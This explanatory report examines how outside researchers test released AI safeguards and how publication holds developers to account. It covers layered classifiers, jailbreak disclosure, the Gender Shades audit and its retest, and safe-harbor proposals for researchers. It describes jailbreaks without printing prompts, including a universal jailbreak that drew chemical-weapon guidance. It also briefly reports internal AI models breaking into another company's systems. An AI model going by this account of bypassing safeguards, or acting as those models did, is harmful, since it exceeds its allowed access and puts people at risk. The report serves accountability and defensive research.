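# Independent outside research as a check on released AI safeguards

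## What outside researchers test and how publication can hold developers to account

Outside researchers test the safeguards of released AI systems and publish the failures they find. The developer does not employ, pay or select these researchers, who include academics, security researchers, journalists, consumer groups and hobbyists. A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use or output of a released system, such as training a chatbot to refuse a request for a bomb recipe, filtering its answers, or closing an abusive account. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, test their own safeguards before release and publish some of the results. Outsiders can check those results against the product that the public uses. The value of that check depends on what outsiders can access and on the consequences a developer faces for ignoring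 them.

### The layers between a request and an answer

Developers stack safeguards because each one leaks. The engineers' term, which appears in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is "defense in depth".

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to write a working attack on a hospital's computers. The first limit is which version of the model the user's account can access. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a less guarded version of the same model, only to a small group of trusted partners, so ordinary customers can't use it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk also get a different version of its GPT-6 Astra model, one that refuses more.

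The next safeguard is the safety classifier, a separate AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it rates as harmful. In Fable 5, this check has two stages, the trade publication SC Media reported at launch. The first screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. If it blocks the request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

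If the classifier misses the request, the model may still decline it, because Anthropic has also trained the model to refuse such requests (refusal training). If the model starts to write the attack anyway, a classifier on the output side can still cut the answer off. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers an earlier model, describes classifiers on both sides of the conversation, backed by a slower check called offline monitoring. Offline monitors are more accurate because they do not have to keep pace with a live chat. They come too late to stop the answer, but they can still catch the user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company summarizes individual exchanges and looks across the summaries for abuse that shows only in aggregate. It can then warn the account holder or close the account.

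A fair test of a safeguard has to count the harmless requests it blocks, called false positives, as well as the harmful ones it lets through. Anthropic accepts many false positives on purpose. It sets its classifiers to catch a band of probably innocent requests, a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later a retrained classifier cut such biology downgrades by about 85% in the company's tests.

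The layers also make it hard to compare a developer's results with an outsider's. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure describes refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company's jailbreak tests run on the model directly, without the classifiers that protect the public product. An outsider tests all the live layers at once. If a harmful answer gets through, every live layer failed on that request, though offline monitoring may still catch it later. When a request is refused, the tester often cannot tell which layer stopped it.

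### Who does the testing

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort testers by their distance from the developer: in-house staff, evaluators under contract, and researchers with no contract. They note grey areas throughout.

| | What they can see | Who chooses the questions | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | Unreleased models, logs, each layer separately | The developer | The developer |
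| Contracted evaluators | Whatever the contract grants, usually a model through a remote interface | Both sides, by negotiation | Both sides, under terms that are rarely public |
| Outside researchers | The released product, as any customer sees it | The researcher | The researcher, unless they have signed a secrecy agreement |

In-house staff know the most about a developer's systems, but they are also the least free to say what they know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company that wants to ship quickly also decides whether its system is too risky to ship, and its safety teams can be pressured to narrow their scope or sign off early.

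Hiring an outside organisation (a "contracted evaluator") reduces that conflict but does not remove it. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. Developers can also decide whether it happens. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises outside testing of safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it. The tested system may also differ from the released one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. This is a sensible way to learn what a model could do if misused, but it cannot show whether the released safeguards work.

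Developers have given contracted evaluators deeper access in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two pilots in which evaluators worked inside a developer. In March, one staff member of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had broken into another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved. Both pilots concerned AI that the companies use internally, which researchers without contracted access could not have examined.

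The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators employee-like access. It is less clear who has final say over the reports. Charnock and colleagues want the evaluator to keep editorial control, with the developer having only a narrow right to redact sensitive details. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the arrangement's independence, and that companies still largely dictate what evaluators assess, who pays and what is published.

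Outside researchers, by contrast, have little access but can choose their own questions. They have less freedom in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. When a developer admits participants, may pay them, and binds them to secrecy, they are more like contracted evaluators than the word "outsider" suggests.

### From a finding to a consequence

Publication can hold a developer to account only if someone finds a flaw, the public learns of it, the developer has to respond, and failing to respond adequately brings consequences the developer wants to avoid.

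Publication can't hold developers accountable if researchers are deterred from testing. Terms of service often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel warn that broad readings of such clauses have this effect. Researchers may also lose the accounts they need for their work, so some have asked developers for a "safe harbor", a promise not to penalize good-faith testers.

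Findings may also never reach the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, looked for places to report a jailbreak and found that among the leading developers only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, that route was a bug bounty that required an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent.

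In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. One unanswered email is weak evidence about an industry. Barton-Cooper reported the flaw and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so neither is a neutral source. But *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) provides similar evidence. It cites a case study in which even major providers responded slowly, and notes that vendors differ widely on whether they acknowledge AI-specific flaws at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers avoid replying for legal reasons, because a written record of a known flaw could later help a plaintiff prove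 negligence. When developers do reply, they grade the severity of the flaw themselves, often against a rubric that the reporter cannot see.

The last link, consequences for developers, is the hardest to supply because outside researchers cannot impose them, though customers, courts, regulators and the press can. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare two of Anthropic's policies. For cyberattacks, Anthropic lets anyone report a Fable 5 jailbreak without an NDA and publish once the two sides have agreed on timing. For biological and chemical weapons, arguably the graver danger, it keeps its closed programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the open channel followed a US government order over a reported cyber jailbreak. A single case cannot rule out other explanations, such as a software flaw being easier to discuss in public than a pathogen, but this one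 is what we would expect if outside consequences push developers to allow publication.

New American laws do little for outside researchers. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois act that requires large developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028, and a California act that certifies verification organisations but does not require any developer to use one. Both acts concern evaluators who work with the developer's cooperation.

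### What software security worked out first

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products fought for decades over how those flaws should be reported, fixed and published. They settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets a limited time to fix the flaw, and the finder then publishes. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between. It takes in reports, contacts every affected vendor, coordinates the fixes and publishes an advisory.

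The publication deadline is the main thing that holds vendors to account. Under the older norms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, it was a few months, and no single vendor could suppress a finding indefinitely. A vendor that ignored a report faced publication anyway, so staying silent was no longer the easy option. Two other tools developed alongside the deadline. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives vendors and users a shared scale for how serious a flaw is, and bug bounties pay people who find flaws. According to CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disclosure practices have in many cases shortened the time between discovery and repair. These norms are under pressure even in software, where non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) have been spreading through bounty programmes. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty, asks why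 anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

AI has parts of this system, but they are poorly connected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and three let the reporter stay anonymous. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Many of the AI researchers consulted for the paper did not know that the developers' reporting channels existed. The paper proposes a single form that can send one report to several developers and to CERT. A common severity scale for jailbreaks was still a draft in mid-2026.

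Better plumbing will not remove three ways in which AI flaws differ from ordinary bugs.

Longpre and Appel point out that a weakness in one model often appears in a rival's because the systems are alike. Software has a similar problem when many products share a component, and CERT exists partly to handle it. In AI, someone who finds a flaw usually has to notify each company separately, and an NDA with one may make it legally unclear whether they can warn the others.

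**Fixes are often partial.** A programmer can usually find and correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data. CSET concluded early on that patches for such systems often fix only part of the problem, and that they cost money or reduce performance. For quick repairs, Anthropic generates many variations on a known jailbreak and trains a classifier on them, which works well against similar attacks but less well against unfamiliar ones. Google has argued that disclosure programmes do not suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class. They can both be right, because blocking one class leaves the others, and Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible".

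**Behaviour varies from run to run.** The same prompt may fail nine times and work on the tenth, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of how common a flaw is. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports to state how often the bad output appears. Even a low rate matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One of OpenAI's Astra tests accounts for this by passing the model only if it avoids unsafe help on all n attempts.

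Variation also makes retesting laborious. To show that a fix has cut a failure rate from 10% to 5%, by the usual statistical standard (5% significance, 80% power), a researcher needs roughly 430 tries before the fix and as many after it. Typing these by hand would be tedious, and many terms of service restrict automated querying.

### Whether publication helps attackers

A jailbreak is a piece of text that a reader can reuse with little skill. Universal jailbreaks have outdated CSET's earlier judgement that published attacks on machine-learning systems were too brittle to be of much practical use. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want far more disclosure, hold that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak openly, because malicious users could exploit it before the developer reacts. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Publication can be risky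 even after the developer repairs its model, because variants of the attack may still work on it and rival companies may not have fixed their own models.

The usual reply, which security professionals have long held about software, is that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. Anthropic repeats this view in explaining why it lets Fable 5 do some security work, but it was writing about bugs an AI might find in software, not about jailbreaks of the AI. The argument assumes that defenders can act on what they learn, and that assumption is weaker when fixes are partial.

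The practice of publishing a finding without the instructions for reproducing it does carry over. A researcher can wait for a fix or a deadline, then publish what failed, how often, and how the developer responded, while withholding the prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit NDAs in roughly this way, keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but leaving researchers free to publish a general account. Without the prompts, however, readers cannot repeat the test and must trust whoever ran it.

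Secrecy also protects less than one might hope. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Anthropic works with specialist firms that watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which suggests that attackers do not depend on academic papers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute cautiously support disclosure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed the developers' bounty programmes, warned that having one does not by itself make a model safer, and left open how public such programmes should be.

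Attackers can learn almost nothing from much outside research, such as studies of how often a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice or how often a face-analysis product misreads women's faces. Withholding such findings mostly protects the developer's reputation.

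## The 2018 audit of facial-analysis software and its retest

Face-analysis software was the subject of an early public audit of commercial AI, and researchers later retested it. The products guess a person's sex, age or mood from a photograph, and Microsoft, IBM and others sold them to software developers. The case matters because outsiders measured the same products before and after the audit was published, although an accuracy gap is not strictly a failed safeguard.

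Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, came to the subject by accident while building a wall projection that people controlled by moving their heads. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the commercial face tracker it used worked so unreliably on darker skin that a lighter-skinned teammate had to demonstrate the piece. Buolamwini, who is black, then tried photos of herself on other programs. Several found no face, and those that found one consistently got her sex wrong.

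### The audit

To find out whether this was a wider problem, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, first had to build a new test set, because the existing ones contained too few dark-skinned women to reveal a failure on them. Dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people pictured in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. The new set held official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and most of their members have skin at either the light or the dark end of the human range. A dermatologist graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin type that doctors use to judge the risk of sun damage. The researchers called the first three steps "lighter" and the last three "darker". Darker women made up 21.3% of the new set.

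In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the products of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which belongs to the Chinese company Megvii. They needed no special access, because all three companies offered the service to any developer. Each program labelled each face male or female, and these are the shares it got wrong:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
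| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

For women with the darkest skin, two of the three programs were wrong more than 46% of the time, which is barely better than chance. A buyer who saw only the last column might still have found the software tolerable.

Photo quality can't fully explain the errors, though the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied widely. There Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter women, but got 23.8% of darker women wrong. They did not blame skin colour alone, because it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photos.

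### Notice and the first replies

Buolamwini and Gebru handled the result much as a security researcher handles a software flaw, by telling the companies before the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. (MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page gives the date as 22 December.) *The New York Times* reported the findings with the names on 9 February 2018, about seven weeks later.

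IBM was the most forthcoming. Ruchir Puri, then chief architect of its Watson AI system, later told the Associated Press that he had "responded pretty much right away" (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). IBM said that a replacement was nearly ready and that it had tested the new version on a similar set of faces. Quartz reported that, by IBM's figures, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 3.5%. Microsoft sent a short statement saying it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy. Face++ had not replied by 6 February.

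All three companies released new versions of their software. IBM released its version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days, and Face++ one day after Microsoft, too soon to be a reaction to Microsoft's release. Microsoft attributed its improvement to broader training and test data, new data collection focused on skin tone, sex and age, and a more precise classifier.

### The retest

On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested two companies that the first paper had not named: Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. The error rates for darker women were:

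| | May 2017 | August 2018 | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | unknown |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | unknown |

Both newly added programs made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The set contains about 270 darker-skinned women, so Amazon's program misclassified roughly 85 of them. With that many faces, chance could shift Amazon's error rate by five or six percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap between it and Microsoft or Face++. The error rates also exclude any face that a program failed to detect, which was the problem that had prompted Buolamwini's inquiry.

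IBM had reported an error of 3.46% for darker women, but the researchers measured 16.97% in the retest. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the researchers counted every answer, as they had the first time. Only the researchers' count allows a comparison with 2017, though neither count is dishonest. By their count, IBM had halved its error, well short of the "nearly tenfold" improvement it had announced.

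Face++, which had ignored the researchers, improved by the most percentage points. How a company responds to researchers may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it fixes its product.

### How much the comparison can prove

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit pushed the named companies to improve. In the retest, all three were far more accurate than Amazon on darker-skinned women, and two were far more accurate than Kairos. But nobody had published 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so there is only one measurement for each, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start.

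Amazon is very unlikely to have improved as much as the three audited companies. IBM made the smallest proportional gain of the three, cutting its error by about half. If Amazon had matched that over the same period, it would have started out wrong on about 64% of darker women, which is worse than guessing. The same calculation gives Kairos a starting error of 46%. Two of the 2017 programs did about that badly on the darkest-skinned women, so Kairos could have improved as much as IBM.

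Even if the named companies did improve faster, naming may not have been the reason. IBM's Puri said in February 2018 that the company's new model had been in development for eight or nine months and wasn't "specifically a response to her paper". By that account, work began in the middle of 2017, about half a year before IBM received the notice. The audit can't have prompted the work, though it may have clarified its goals or sped up the release. When Microsoft responded, it too said it was already at work.

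The researchers also chose the two newcomers deliberately, picking Kairos partly because it had publicly engaged with the first study. Kairos therefore knew of the problem, yet still had a 22.5% error six months after publication. Its chief executive said that the research had inspired a new algorithm, which Kairos released that October, after the retest but before the results came out. Knowing of the problem seems to have been enough to prompt a change at Kairos, even though the first study had not named it. The change came more slowly than at the named companies, but a small firm might have been slower in any case.

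For Amazon, there is partial evidence from before its results were made public. Buolamwini wrote to its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reports that the company did not reply directly and that its accuracy had not improved when it was retested a couple of months later. This is consistent with a private warning carrying less weight than a public one, but two months is a short time, and Microsoft and Face++ had needed six.

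### Amazon's rebuttal

Amazon publicly disputed the findings when they appeared in January 2019. Matt Wood, a general manager at its cloud-computing arm AWS, called them "misleading" in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Wood objected that the researchers had used a version from before Amazon's improvements in November. He said they had also tested facial analysis, which guesses traits such as sex, while police use facial recognition, which matches a face to an identity. They had not stated their confidence threshold either, he said, though Amazon tells police to accept only matches with 99% confidence or more. Amazon's own test, on more than 12,000 images from six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

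Analysis and recognition are different tasks, as Amazon said. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, made the same distinction in *Note to Press* (2019), which accused news coverage of confusing the two. An error in guessing sex does not show how often the police software would match the wrong person, but it was reason enough to check the police software, as 26 researchers argued in an open letter. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, a former principal scientist at AWS. Later that year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, they falsely matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm.

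Amazon's other objections were weaker. The audit tested the software in August, so an update released in November doesn't show that the audit was wrong, and Buolamwini pointed out that customers sometimes stay on old versions. As for the threshold, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the few known police clients, told reporters that it did not set one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it used the matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Amazon's own test is hard to assess because the company said little about who was in it and reported results by ethnicity, while the audit's main finding concerned sex and skin type together.

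### Whether the companies tuned to the test

A company that knows what is in a test can prepare for it without making a better product. Raji and Buolamwini say that nobody had given the set of portraits to any company or released it publicly before the retest, although a note in the 2018 paper pointed readers to a download. Keeping the set secret would have given little protection anyway, because the portraits came from parliamentary websites, the paper explained how to assemble them, and IBM had built its own set within weeks. Raji and Buolamwini also raised the possibility that the updated software did well on these faces and worse on others.

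*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) checked whether the improvements held for different faces. In October 2019 it tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, on photos of 80 celebrities. The gap in accuracy at guessing sex between the best-served and worst-served of the four groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.50 at Amazon and 19.10 at Clarifai. The gains at the audited companies had evidently carried over to new people, and Amazon had closed its gap too, regardless of what it said about the audit. Amazon's November 2018 update came after Buolamwini's letter but before the public naming, so it is hard to tell how much credit the audit deserves. Celebrities are a slightly easy test, because all three companies also sold software that names famous faces and may well have trained on some of the same people.

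The results for guessing age were quite different. Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points and again did worst on darker-skinned women, while Clarifai's gap was 11 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the task that was tested. There are no earlier figures for age to show whether the gaps had grown or shrunk, but they were present nearly two years after the field's most famous paper had shown the industry where to look for them.

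### What became of the products

The repairs also raised a problem of consent. To make up for the lack of varied photos, IBM assembled a database of a million faces from pictures posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The pictures' licences allowed reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to their use in a facial-recognition dataset.

In June 2020, amid the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial-recognition business, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Quartz traces IBM's exit partly to the protests and partly to *Gender Shades*. Microsoft later decided to retire the feature that classifies faces by sex, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group Buolamwini founded. The group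 no longer gives out the original portraits, because European privacy law now protects many of them. It planned to release the programs' original outputs instead, which would let others check the 2018 calculations but not run the test on a new product.

The audit's method stayed in use longer than the products it tested. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, traces many later audits of image software to the 2018 audit.

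### What carries over to generative AI

Much of the procedure would work on a chatbot. An outsider with an ordinary developer's account can run a fixed test on several competing chatbots, warn their developers, publish the results with names, and score the retest in the same way. A researcher who plans to name three developers can easily avoid the missing baseline by testing two more on the same day and withholding those results until the retest. The age-guessing result is a reason to add a few related tasks that no one has publicised.

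Fixing an AI safeguard differs from fixing a facial classifier because attackers adapt. Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, called the work on its classifier mainly a technical challenge that required more varied data and more careful measurement. That approach was possible because the faces stayed the same and the legislators pictured weren't trying to fool the software. People who want a chatbot's help with a weapon do try to get past its safeguards, and when one wording stops working they look for another. Rerunning last year's jailbreaks therefore shows mainly whether the developer has blocked them. A fair retest needs testers who are free to invent new attacks, but that changes the test, so a lower success rate may mean either a stronger safeguard or less skilful testers.

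The incentives for fixing facial-analysis software and for tightening AI safeguards also differ. When the three companies improved their software for darker-skinned women, their overall error rates also fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, which gave them a better product to sell. Tightening a safeguard usually causes more false positives, which paying customers notice.

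## Suspended accounts and the 2024 proposal for a safe harbor

Researchers could retest the facial-analysis programs because the companies still sold ordinary access fifteen months after the first test. People who test the safeguards of a chatbot or an image generator can't count on keeping their access. To learn whether a model refuses a dangerous request, they have to make one, and their contract with the developer usually forbids that.

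### What customers agree to

Customers accept terms of service, which are the contract, and a usage policy, which lists what they may not do with the system. Breaching the usage policy also breaches the contract, so the developer can close the account or sue.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" or extract answers automatically. A jailbreak test breaks the first rule, and repeating it often enough to measure a failure rate usually breaks the second. OpenAI can also suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else".

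Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and the company may suspend an account on suspicion alone. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic invites users to email it about harmful answers, but they need permission before they go looking for them.

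Developers have reason to set such rules, because an honest tester and someone planning a poisoning may type exactly the same words, and the developer sees little else.

Researchers have lost their accounts because of the rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot start-up Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check or count the cases.

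### Reid Southen, Tim Boucher and Midjourney

The best-known suspension was that of Reid Southen, who has drawn concept art for films including *The Hunger Games* and *Matrix Resurrections*. Late in 2023 he noticed that Midjourney's newest version could produce a picture very close to a famous still from *Joker*. He tried other films and got similar results with almost no effort. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies.

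Marcus and Southen then investigated together for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the summary of their article, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, they write that Midjourney banned them three times for looking into its training material. Longpre and colleagues add that the suspensions came without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

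In its terms from that December, Midjourney threatened anyone who knowingly infringes copyright and costs the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues read this as a deterrent to copyright research. On its face, the threat applies only to infringers, but Southen's test consisted of getting the program to produce infringing pictures, so a tester in his position could not be sure of being exempt.

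The evidence doesn't establish Marcus's claim that the ban was retaliation and showed "consciousness of guilt". Every account of the case comes from Southen or from people who have written with him (he is also a co-author of the safe-harbor paper), and routine enforcement of Midjourney's terms would have looked the same from outside. Whatever the motive, wiping the history destroyed the record of the test, except for what Southen had saved.

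A second Midjourney case involved a safeguard that failed. Tim Boucher, an independent researcher in Canada, was illustrating a book early in 2024 when the program produced nude images in response to innocuous prompts, despite the company's "PG-13" rule. Boucher took the finding to a news site, which reproduced it, according to The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform*. Daily Dot reports that Midjourney deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article on the flaw appeared on 1 February. The company gave no reason. When Daily Dot's reporters ran a similar test, the filter still let nudity through.

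Only days had passed, and a repair might have taken longer, but Boucher could no longer check for one. When a developer bans the person who found a flaw, that person cannot repeat the test later, so a retest depends on someone else taking an interest.

### The research that doesn't happen

Bans also affect researchers who are never banned themselves. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on informal conversations with others in the field, describe researchers who wait for someone else to go first and then copy what that person did without penalty. Some choose milder topics than the ones they consider important. Others share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts.

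Much of the outside research had focused on two companies' models, for reasons that had little to do with which products most needed testing. Researchers could download Meta's Llama 2 and run it on their own machines, so they had no account to lose. OpenAI's models were popular and powerful, and the company was often lax in enforcing its rules.

Papers on jailbreaks appear all the time, so it is fair to question how much the rules deter research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reply that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess, and that thousands of less connected researchers may not want to take the risk. They give no figures. The 2024 paper also acknowledges that the conversations behind it left out anyone whom the rules had deterred completely, so the size of the effect is unknown.

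### What seven companies allowed in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues read the published policies of seven developers and recorded what each offered an outside researcher. Some of their results:

| | Legal protection for research | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for blocking a request | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, and "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
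| Google | None | No | Some | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Some | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Permits stress testing but makes no legal promise | No | No | No |

The security protections covered traditional problems such as breaking into someone else's account, but not getting a chatbot to produce hate speech or weapon instructions, which is what most safeguards exist to prevent. OpenAI's entry is wider because the company extended its policy in January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper. The scope was still vague, and OpenAI did not answer when the researchers emailed to ask whether its usage policy exempted research.

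A survey of documents can't show how companies behave. The survey marks Midjourney "yes" for appeals, but Boucher wrote to the company's only email address after the ban and had received no reply when The Debrief published its story.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

The paper's 23 authors ask developers to make two voluntary commitments, and they supply a text for each.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It agrees to treat the testing as authorized access under American hacking law, to bring no claim for bypassing copyright protections, and to waive any of its terms that would forbid the work. If a third party sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. The safe harbor does not protect researchers from criminal charges.

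The technical safe harbor addresses account suspensions, which a promise not to sue doesn't prevent. The company commits to making "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and it doesn't restrict research for being against its interests. It also sets up an access programme with independent review of proposals, hears appeals, and reinstates researchers it has wrongly penalized. "Reasonable efforts" is a weaker commitment than the flat promise not to sue, although a suspension is far more likely than a lawsuit.

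Both commitments would cover attempts to elicit anything that the usage policy forbids. In return, researchers accept duties that the authors borrowed from software security:

- They test only the systems that the company has placed in scope.
- They report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal.
- They don't invade privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or harm other users.
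- If a flaw exposes other people's data, they stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies.

Southen and Boucher would have had trouble meeting the second duty, since both findings became public almost immediately. A 90-day wait makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could reuse to get weapon instructions. It is harder to justify for a program that shows nudity to people who didn't ask for it, because users would gain more from the warning than attackers would.

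### Who decides what counts as good faith

In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, because a company embarrassed by a finding would otherwise judge the researcher who made it. They want good faith to be judged after the research, based on the researcher's conduct, which the researcher could justify in court if necessary. Anyone who follows the rules would qualify, whether or not they hold a university post.

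Decisions about researchers' accounts need to be made faster than courts can make them, so the 2024 proposal suggests that universities, non-profits or government bodies, rather than the developer, vouch for researchers. Each organisation would have its own access keys, the codes that identify a customer to the system, and would be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta already had a similar arrangement for its social-media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The proposal recommends starting with the partners of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing resources with researchers. It also acknowledges that a company could defeat the scheme by accepting very few partners or excluding those that criticise it.

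A company that won't give up control over access could at least run a fair appeals process. The paper's appendix sketches how one might work:

1. Before testing, the researcher registers a name, an access key, an affiliation, the topics to be tested and a timeline.
2. When the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they may suspend the account.
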